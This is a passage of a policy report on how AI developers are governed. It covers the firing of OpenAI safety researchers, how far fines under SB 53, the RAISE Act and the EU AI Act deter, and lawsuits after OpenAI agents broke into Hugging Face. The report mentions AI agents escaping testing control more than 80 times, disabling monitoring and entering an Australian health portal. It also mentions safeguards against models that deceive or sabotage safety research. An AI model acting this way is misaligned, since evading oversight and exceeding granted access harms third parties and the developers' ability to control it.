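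OpenAI probably gave up little by that decision. Its finance chief had already told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, and it had raised $122 billion from private investors in March. Staying private also doesn't free a company from pressure from its investors. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, so it has to keep raising money, and it was already a private company when its investors helped bring Altman back in 2023.

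### What happens to people who object

Someone inside a lab who thinks a decision is dangerous can argue against it, tell an outsider or leave. Several safety researchers have left OpenAI and criticised it publicly. Jan Leike went to Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and William Saunders later testified to the US Senate. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing such accounts with the dates of product launches and policy changes, to see whether people who left separately describe the same decline.

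The comparison would be useful, but it would leave out everyone who was satisfied and stayed, as well as dissatisfied people who kept quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. Few former employees had complained before then, but that is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

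In October 2026, three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, announced that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

Their accounts in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) differ in detail. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the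 IT department to remove her access.

OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with METR. It called their conduct a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that it fires people for raising concerns and said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, including continued cooperation with outside researchers.

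Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the evidence, and the company has not published the details. Withholding them may protect the three people it fired as well as the company. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets, some of which could be dangerous if misused, and a researcher can be right about safety but careless with documents. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but by December it had let in outside evaluators.

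The firings could discourage other staff whichever account is true. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone fired, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is". An employee who is unsure what she may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Structural secrecy works this way even if the company does not want it.

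Barkett and colleagues propose that a company record every safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it to someone who is not responsible for the launch. This record would make it harder to punish someone for objecting, and would help an honest company show that it had fired someone for another reason.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The act protects reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, but not to METR, so an employee who tells METR too much would probably need other legal protection.

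### Universities and non-profit labs

In academic research, the first group to publish a result gets most of the credit, which helps the group win grants and its members find jobs. A group that spends six months checking whether its method could help criminals may see a rival publish first. Once a paper is published, nobody can withdraw the knowledge in it, whereas a company can at least switch off a model that it runs on its own computers.

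Ethics committees in the United States do little about this because they exist to protect people who take part in research, and under federal rules they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. A project that trains a model to find security flaws may need no approval if it has no human subjects, even though a project that tests a chatbot on 50 volunteers may need it.

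Funders have more influence, because they can ask questions before the work begins. Stanford University has tried withholding some grants for AI research until the applicants explain how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A company's investors could ask for the same, but unlike most grant-givers, they stand to profit from a quick release.

Academics with permanent posts can also criticise their employers with little fear of losing their jobs. Doctoral students have much less freedom, because the head of their lab controls their funding and writes their references. Universities can rarely afford to train frontier models, so the danger from their research comes mostly from the methods they publish.

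Non-profit labs depend on donors, and a donor who cares about safety can pay for work that no customer would buy. But it is hard to fund a large lab through donations alone. OpenAI began as a non-profit and set up a profit-making arm in 2019 because it needed more money than donors would give.

A non-profit that evaluates other organisations' models depends on the developers for access. METR, one such non-profit, declined to comment on the firing of the researchers who had worked with it. This may have been ordinary discretion about another organisation's staff, but an evaluator that expects to need OpenAI's permission again also has a reason to avoid a quarrel. Barkett and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have access that developers can't refuse, funding from sources other than the developers, and the right to publish what they find.

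### What gets safety work funded inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. The studies covered fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Over those years staff became more aware of such problems, the work became more professional, and companies adopted more guidelines and software tools. But many of those expected to do the work still lacked training, expertise and support from their organisations.

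A company may find it easier to adopt a safety tool than to change how it makes decisions. A checklist costs little and rarely delays anything, but giving a safety team more staff or the right to delay a product takes resources or authority from other parts of the business. According to insiders, one OpenAI safety team did not get the chips it asked for, even though the company had publicly promised it computing power.

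The evidence shows more clearly what staff lack than why they lack it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each, and only two used controlled experiments. An engineer can tell an interviewer that her team has no budget for testing, but the executive who refused the money may have had reasons she never heard. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the review listed Microsoft as their employer. That may have helped them understand how large companies work, but it also gives them a stake in the industry's reputation.

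The findings apply only loosely to frontier developers. Most of the studies were not about catastrophic risk, and a bank that checks its lending software for bias faces more familiar dangers than a company that trains the most capable models. About 80 per cent of the studies included people in the United States and only nine included anyone in Asia, so they are very limited evidence about Chinese labs.

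Deng and colleagues recommend that companies build safety work into product development instead of adding a separate tool or document at the end. This could make funding steadier, because a manager can cut a separate team's budget more easily than a test the product must pass to reach the next stage. But it could make the work less independent if the manager who wants to launch the product also decides what counts as passing. Deng and colleagues also advise policymakers to use the prospect of regulation, which can give companies a reason to hire and train people before any rule takes effect.

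## Do penalties make AI firms comply?

Deng and colleagues expect the prospect of regulation to change what companies do. That depends partly on what happens to a company that breaks the rules. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker applied the assumption of rational choice to lawbreaking. Write k for what it costs a firm to comply, F for the penalty and ρ for the chance of having to pay it. A firm that cares only about money complies if

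k < ρF

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. The penalty deters only if the chance of paying it is at least k/F. If k is larger than F, the penalty can't deter, because the chance of paying can't exceed 100 per cent.

A firm pays a penalty only if someone outside it discovers the breach, the authorities then bring a case, and they win. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, the chance of a case after discovery is 50 per cent, and the chance of the authorities winning once they bring it is 60 per cent, the firm has only a 15 per cent chance of paying.

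A legislature can raise the expected penalty by raising the fine, F, which costs almost nothing, or the chance of punishment, ρ, which takes investigators. Becker's reasoning therefore favours large fines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses an example based on Indian data law to reach a different conclusion. In the example, compliance costs a firm 100 million rupees a year, the largest fine is 2.5 billion, and bad publicity would cost another 1 billion. Compliance pays once the chance of punishment passes 3 per cent, so the law will fail only if the regulator lacks the resources to catch anyone. But complying can require an AI developer to delay a product, and the size of the fine matters a great deal when it does.

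### What the laws threaten

The European Union can impose the largest fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

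California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

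New York's RAISE Act will apply similar duties from 1 January 2027. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators cut these maximums to a tenth of their original size to bring them closer to California's.

For a developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, about what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, a fine of 3 per cent of a year's revenue at the same rate would be about $2 billion. If obeying a rule would delay the developer's next model by six weeks and lose it 5 per cent of its revenue over that time, compliance would cost about $390 million. The fine would therefore deter it from breaking the rule if the chance of paying exceeded about 19 per cent.

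| Penalty | Maximum | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine based on $68bn of revenue (current annual rate) | $2.04bn | 19% |
| EU fine based on $50bn (Anthropic's likely total for 2026) | $1.5bn | 26% |
| EU fine based on $4.59bn (Anthropic's total for 2025) | $138m | Cannot deter |
| One SB 53 violation | $1m | Cannot deter |
| One repeat violation of the RAISE Act | $3m | Cannot deter |

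The middle rows matter because Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast, from $4.59 billion in 2025 to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. If "preceding" means the year before the Commission's decision, a fine in December 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. A few weeks later, once 2026 was the preceding year, the limit would be about $1.5 billion. A slow investigation would therefore let the Commission threaten a much larger fine, as long as the company keeps growing.

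The 19 per cent figure also depends on the Commission imposing the maximum fine. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and a fine of half the maximum would deter only if the chance of being fined were above 38 per cent. A delay might also cost less than $390 million if some customers waited, or far more if they moved to a rival for good.

A $1 million penalty for a single violation would not deter this developer, even if payment were certain. The state would need to prove about 390 violations for the penalties to match the cost of the delay. SB 53's penalty clause has no rule for counting violations, so a court might have to decide whether a month of ignoring a safety framework is one violation or many.

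European regulators can also threaten a company's sales. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer in the example made a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing them for six months would cost it $6.8 billion, and a 6 per cent chance of that loss would outweigh the cost of the delay. But withdrawing a model would also hurt the European businesses that use it, so the Commission might hesitate, and a developer that expects this will take the threat less seriously.

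Anthropic itself wants higher penalties. It has proposed fines based on a company's global revenue that rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

### Why do firms comply when fines are small?

Becker's rule implies that a developer should ignore SB 53 whenever compliance costs more than the penalty. Yet firms in other industries often seem to obey rules they could profitably break. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American regulators rarely inspected polluters and seldom fined those they caught, but most firms still appeared to comply most of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox.

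Harrington's explanation was that regulators can treat firms with a bad record more harshly. In an invented example, complying costs a factory $1 million a year. Each year inspectors visit 10 per cent of the factories with a clean record, and put violators on a watch list without fining them. They also visit 60 per cent of the factories on the list each year, fine violators $1 million, and take those that comply off the list.

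A factory on the list faces an expected fine of $600,000 a year, so under the simple rule it would break the law to save the $1 million that complying costs. But complying also gets it off the list, and it can then expect to be left alone for about ten years. If it discounts each later year's money by 10 per cent, violating for ever costs it $6 million. Complying whenever it is on the list costs only $2.6 million, so the threat of extra attention gives it a reason to comply that the fine alone does not.

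Still, this factory breaks the rule whenever it is off the list, so it complies only about one year in seven. Harrington's model can explain why small fines have some effect, but with these numbers it can't explain why most firms would comply most of the time. The paradox may also be weaker than it sounds. In 2006, the economists Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle found in Norwegian data that minor breaches were common, while serious ones were rarer and brought credible threats of harsh punishment. This pattern is much closer to what Becker would have predicted.

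A simpler explanation for AI developers' compliance is that the laws require little that they weren't already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared American state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had passed. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that many frontier companies already followed.

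Developers can also lower the cost of compliance by changing their own obligations. Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and may revise it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If publishing a document costs $100,000, a $1 million penalty deters a company from failing to publish once the chance of paying exceeds 10 per cent. The same penalty fails to deter a company from releasing a valuable model that its framework requires it to hold back. Compliance with SB 53 could therefore be high because companies file their documents, even if the law has never delayed a release.

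OpenAI has spent money on safeguards beyond those SB 53 requires. After the Hugging Face break-in, it said tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also asked California to make developers monitor new models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier.

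Such a rule would make rivals pay for safeguards that OpenAI was already paying for. Darren Kimura, whose company sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might also be necessary. Any such protection would be limited unless California lowered its $500 million threshold, since most of the law's duties don't apply to small developers.

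### What inspections and publicity achieve

Regulators often inspect the workplaces where they expect trouble, so comparing inspected workplaces with others can give highly inaccurate results, as *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns. But California's workplace safety agency chose some inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) could therefore compare 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

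In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment, wages or a firm's chance of survival.

The study measures only the added effect of an actual visit, because workplaces in both groups knew that an inspector might come. It doesn't measure how much firms fear fines in general. The improvement may have come from a fine, the fear of a second visit, or an inspector pointing out a hazard. Scholz and Gray gave the last explanation for their own results.

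The independent evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic could draw attention to hazards in the same way, but AI developers often gain less from removing them than factory owners do.

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson, who had worked on the inspection study, examined how firms react when a regulator punishes another firm. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about workplaces with penalties above a cut-off of about $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cut-off had probably behaved much alike, so the press release was the main difference between them. Johnson found that after a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections for the same improvement.

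Since the fines on either side of the cut-off were nearly the same, the neighbouring managers were evidently reacting to the publicity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* allows for this by adding a reputational loss, L, to the fine:

k < ρ(F + L)

Under this version of the rule, even SB 53 could deter the developer in the example. With a 20 per cent chance of punishment, the developer would accept the $390 million delay once F and L together exceeded $1.95 billion. That is about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's value when its shares began trading, so a very small fall in the share price would be enough.

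It is unclear whether an official penalty would have that effect. Newspapers around the world had covered the Hugging Face break-in before any authority acted, so investors and customers may learn little more from a fine. Johnson's result also came from thousands of ordinary workplaces that seldom appear in the news. There are only a few frontier developers, and they already watch one another closely.

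California has also given up some of the benefit of publicity. Developers must report the most serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the reports are exempt from the public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish yearly summaries that don't name the companies. The secrecy is meant to encourage reporting, since a firm that expects a report to damage its reputation has a reason not to recognise an incident as reportable. But it also makes it harder for rivals to learn from a firm's punishment and for customers to avoid that firm.

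### Certain costs and distant penalties

A manager who delays a model accepts a certain loss now to avoid a fine that may never come. Many people would risk the fine, especially if it is likely but not much larger than the certain loss. A firm that compares only expected losses would accept the $390 million delay to avoid a $600 million fine once the chance of paying the fine passed 65 per cent. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formulas for how people weigh losses and probabilities, the threshold is about 82 per cent.

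For the $2 billion fine, the formulas give a threshold of 17 per cent, slightly below the calculating firm's 19 per cent. People give unlikely losses too much weight, and here that roughly offsets their taste for gambling. This suggests that a regulator choosing between penalties with the same expected value should prefer the larger and rarer one. But the formulas were fitted to students' choices about small gambles, so they are a weak guide to how a board would treat a $2 billion fine.

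A fine also deters less if it comes late. If the developer would pay four years after the breach, and it discounts money by 10 per cent a year, the $2 billion fine is worth about $1.4 billion when it makes its decision. The chance of paying must then exceed 28 per cent for the fine to deter it. An executive who expects to leave within four years may largely ignore the fine.

Jolls and colleagues' advice about bright parking tickets suggests that authorities can make up for some of this by acting visibly and early. By the start of October 2026, California had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI. The state said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software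 platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide inquiry and that 15 other states told OpenAI to preserve its records.

A subpoena forces senior people to spend time on the incident long before a court imposes any penalty. It is harder to show that this changed OpenAI's behaviour, because the company had already tightened its security and paused some training in August, before California announced its investigation. Fear of an investigation could have influenced those decisions, but so could the break-in.

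Some people also obey a law because it is the law. Safety frameworks were voluntary promises before 2026, but a large developer that departs from its own now breaks a statute. An engineer may find it easier to object to a decision that is illegal than to one that is only unwise, and a company lawyer may refuse to discuss whether the penalty is worth paying. That could explain why firms comply when fines are small, although managers can also start to treat a small fine as the price of breaking the law. Nobody appears to have measured either effect inside an AI company.

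However, a company can feel a duty to obey the law and want to follow its own framework, yet still interpret both in the way that suits it.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

OpenAI faced such an accusation in February 2026, a little over a month after SB 53 took effect. It had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required for such models. These were meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

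Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

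The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the claim remains an allegation. But the dispute shows why the chance of paying a penalty under SB 53 may be low even when a company's release is public. The state would have to prove that OpenAI broke its own rule, and whether it did depends on an ability nobody can measure well. The law also excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

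Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. If other people share that view, a breach could damage a company's reputation more than you would expect from the small fine.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't clearly fit any of these.

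### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older and broader laws. The state accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents broke into Hugging Face. California also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped.

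Bonta described the break-in as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the figure comes from OpenAI, which told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI told Myrow that it had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. The state cites the June case in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal.

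OpenAI says that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it has cooperated with the Attorney General. The state complains that the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. No court has ruled on the dispute.

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it names two OpenAI entities, the foundation and the business. The expected penalty depends more on what the judge counts as a violation than on the $2,500. If the court counted 80 incidents, the two entities together would owe only $400,000. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. If the court treated each of a million readers of a misleading statement as a separate violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

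California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those profits may be hard to identify, because OpenAI loses money overall and the incident happened during a test rather than in a product it was selling.

A court order could have more effect. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. Ho also thought the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That would help regulators and researchers even if OpenAI paid nothing, though the parties could settle before much of the evidence became public.

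The suit could also lead a calculating firm to publish fewer warnings. To show that the break-in was foreseeable, the state cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, and its reports that agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Courts can reduce the temptation to stay silent by treating a firm that hides a known danger at least as severely as one that warns of it but fails to act.

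### The European inquiries

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions about compliance and use its formal powers only when these aren't enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Scholz would probably support this approach, since a regulator with a severe penalty in reserve can start gently.

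In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their models' break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a breach by either company.

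The Commission can already fine a developer up to the full 3 per cent for negligently answering those requests with incomplete or misleading information, even if the developer broke no other rule. It can therefore punish evasive answers more easily than it can prove that a company's tests were unsafe.

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the Commission fears retaliation, a large fine is less likely, whatever the evidence shows. The companies under investigation may also argue that the AI Act's research exemptions apply because the models were still in testing when they escaped. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules don't cover the testing phase but said they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

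If the courts agree with that official, a developer could be fined for failing to contain a model, but not for testing it carelessly if nothing gets out. If they agree with the companies, developers can't be fined for this kind of accident at all, so the size of the fine won't matter.

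## What do managers do when a new rule arrives?

Courts may take years to settle such questions, and managers must plan in the meantime. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, tested how more than a thousand US managers reacted to information about AI regulation. They randomly assigned each manager to a control group or to one of four groups that read about regulation.

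One group of managers read about a possible general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make large firms assess their own AI systems. Another read about their industry's regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration for healthcare. A third read a reminder that existing laws on accidents, employment and civil rights already apply to AI, and a fourth read about data privacy laws like California's. The managers then rated the importance of layoffs, discrimination, safety, privacy and transparency, and estimated how many of their business processes would use AI in the following year.

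After reading any of the four kinds of information, managers gave more importance to safety and planned to use AI in fewer processes. The average across the sample was about 3.4 processes. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' own summary, notes that not every effect was statistically significant and that none of the four kinds of information raised concern about layoffs. The trade-off between ethical concern and adoption was sharper in small firms. It appeared in healthcare and retail but not in the car and transport industries, where managers seemed more optimistic about AI.

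Managers reacted even when reminded of laws that already applied to them. A fully informed manager of the kind Becker assumed would already have taken those laws into account, so the reminder should have changed little. The reminder probably worked as Scholz and Gray thought factory inspections did, by drawing attention to something busy people had overlooked. But managers who have just read about regulation may also guess that the researchers expect them to show more concern about safety, and answer accordingly.

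The managers also divided an imaginary AI budget among six uses. On average they gave 22 per cent to research and development, 19 per cent to hiring, 16 per cent to training, 15 per cent each to strategy and to buying AI software, and 13 per cent to computing and data. Reading about a general law, an industry regulator or existing law raised the share for strategy by two to three percentage points, mostly by reducing the shares for training and software. Managers also planned to hire more managers, but not more technical staff.

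This looks more like extra planning than extra safety work, though the experiment can't show whether safety work increased because safety wasn't one of the six uses. The shares also had to add up to 100 per cent, so managers had to cut one to raise another, whereas a real company can respond to a rule by increasing its whole budget.

The experiment measured intentions, and these managers adopt AI rather than build it. A hospital can delay buying a chatbot and keep treating patients, but Anthropic sells little besides AI. The effect is more likely to reach a developer through its customers. If regulation makes customers hesitate to buy, the developer loses sales unless it can offer them something safer. Brookings suggests that rules might slow innovation in firms that use AI but encourage it in firms that produce it.

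### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Rules for a developer's customers can also make the developer less careful. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts its model, perhaps for screening patients. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
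2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds a model with safety level g.
4. The specialist adapts it and brings it to a final level s, which can't be lower than g.
5. The product goes on sale and earns revenue that grows with s.

Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing. Each further step in safety costs more than the last. In the simplest version, with the revenue split equally, the profits are

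developer: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level it receives, because any further increase would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer stops at 0.25 for the same reason, so the final level is 0.50.

Now suppose the regulator sets a minimum safety level of 0.40 for the specialist alone, which is below the product's current level. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 even if the developer does no safety work. By doing none, the developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue. The specialist then does all the safety work for a much smaller profit, and the product's final safety falls by a fifth.

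| Minimum level of safety | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule backfires only if the minimum is below the safety level the product would have reached anyway, and the developer earns more by letting the specialist just meet the minimum than by investing as before. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires. A lower minimum changes nothing, and one somewhat higher than 0.50 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some minimum will backfire whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of minimums that backfire widens as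 the developer's share grows.

A different revenue split could prevent the fall in safety from 0.50 to 0.40. If the specialist kept more than 60 per cent of the revenue, the developer would no longer gain by cutting its safety work. But the developer would then earn less than 0.16, so it would have little reason to agree. Laufer and colleagues also consider a case where the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit. In that case, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

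A minimum for the developer removes the temptation. Even a minimum of 0.25, the level it had chosen freely, would keep the final level at 0.50. Stricter minimums for both companies can double safety and raise each company's profit by a third (last row of the table). The companies couldn't reach that result by trusting each other, because if the developer went up to 0.50 without a rule, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer would earn less than before. A rule that binds both lets each rely on the other's work, so companies may sincerely want one, as in the race models.

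Laufer and colleagues did not test the model on real companies. They assume that the regulator enforces the minimum perfectly, that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out, and that customers pay more for safer products. If customers won't pay to prevent harm to strangers, a developer that cares only about profit already does no work to prevent it, so it has nothing to cut when a weak rule arrives. The danger that a weak rule will reduce safety work is therefore greatest for everyday faults, which customers will pay to avoid.

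SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models place duties on the developer, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires in this model. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closer to it. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that Colorado placed duties on companies that develop or deploy AI for decisions about matters such as jobs and credit, rather than on the largest model developers as such. Even under Colorado's act, a general-purpose developer would gain less by cutting safety work than in the model, because many of its other customers would face no minimum and would notice a worse product.

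### When a fine becomes a price

A small penalty can also encourage the conduct it punishes. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents there often collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for being ten or more minutes late. The monthly fee was about $380.

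Before the fine, these six centres each averaged 8 late pick-ups a week. The average rose to about 16 during the 12 weeks of the fine, and to nearly 19 in the four weeks after the centres dropped it. At the four centres that never introduced a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8 over the whole period.

Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine gave parents information. Their contract set a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would exclude the child. Parents could infer from the fine that nothing worse would happen. This also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, since parents still knew what they had learned. Alternatively, parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until they began paying for the extra time.

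Later evidence conflicts with the Haifa result. In online surveys about the same situation, people said they would be late less often if they had to pay a fine. Lateness also fell in a French city that fined late parents. The city had explained the burden on staff, charged more for longer delays and to richer parents, and kept the power to exclude a child as a last resort. Gneezy and Rustichini never claimed that every fine increases lateness, and they expected a very large one to stop parents coming late.

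SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty could work like the 10-shekel daycare fine if developers took it to be the worst that California would do to them. Before 2026, a company couldn't know how courts, customers or legislators would respond if it broke its own safety framework, and that uncertainty may have made it careful. But in its suit against OpenAI, California relies on older laws and asks for much more than money, so other developers can see that paying the SB 53 penalty would not necessarily rule out other legal action.

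The loss of guilt is harder to rule out. An engineer who thinks of a safety test as a duty to the public may feel differently after hearing a manager describe it as a way to avoid a $1 million penalty. Company records would show this if they listed the penalty among the costs of a launch. When accused over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI publicly denied breaking the law and did not treat the penalty as a price worth paying. This is only weak evidence against a loss of guilt, since almost any company would make the same denial.

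### Documents and offices without safety

A company can also respond with symbolic compliance, adopting the documents and offices that a rule calls for without reducing the risk. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed this idea by studying how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but did not make clear what employers had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Judges gradually came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers helped define the standard that courts applied to them.

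*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) found the same weakness in other areas of American law. In fields from environmental protection to securities, an organisation could reduce its liability by showing that it had an "effective" compliance programme. But a firm can easily copy the outward signs of such a programme, and courts struggle to judge whether a programme works, particularly after something has gone wrong. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, a programme's failure to prevent an offence did not prove that it was ineffective.

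Krawiec found little evidence that these programmes reduced misconduct and growing evidence that they did not. They give cheap protection to a firm that profits from breaking the law. They also burden honest firms, which have to match other firms' programmes or face harsher treatment when an employee breaks a rule. Krawiec still believed that most managers sincerely wanted to prevent violations and that some used their programmes to do so.

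The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that AI companies in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, often made fairness testing a formal requirement. They rarely gave it systematic support or staff with the right expertise, so the testing remained improvised. More recent studies found better practice, and some companies now judge employees partly on how well they document tests of a model. But some staff worry that writing these documents is becoming a compliance exercise that people complete without thinking.

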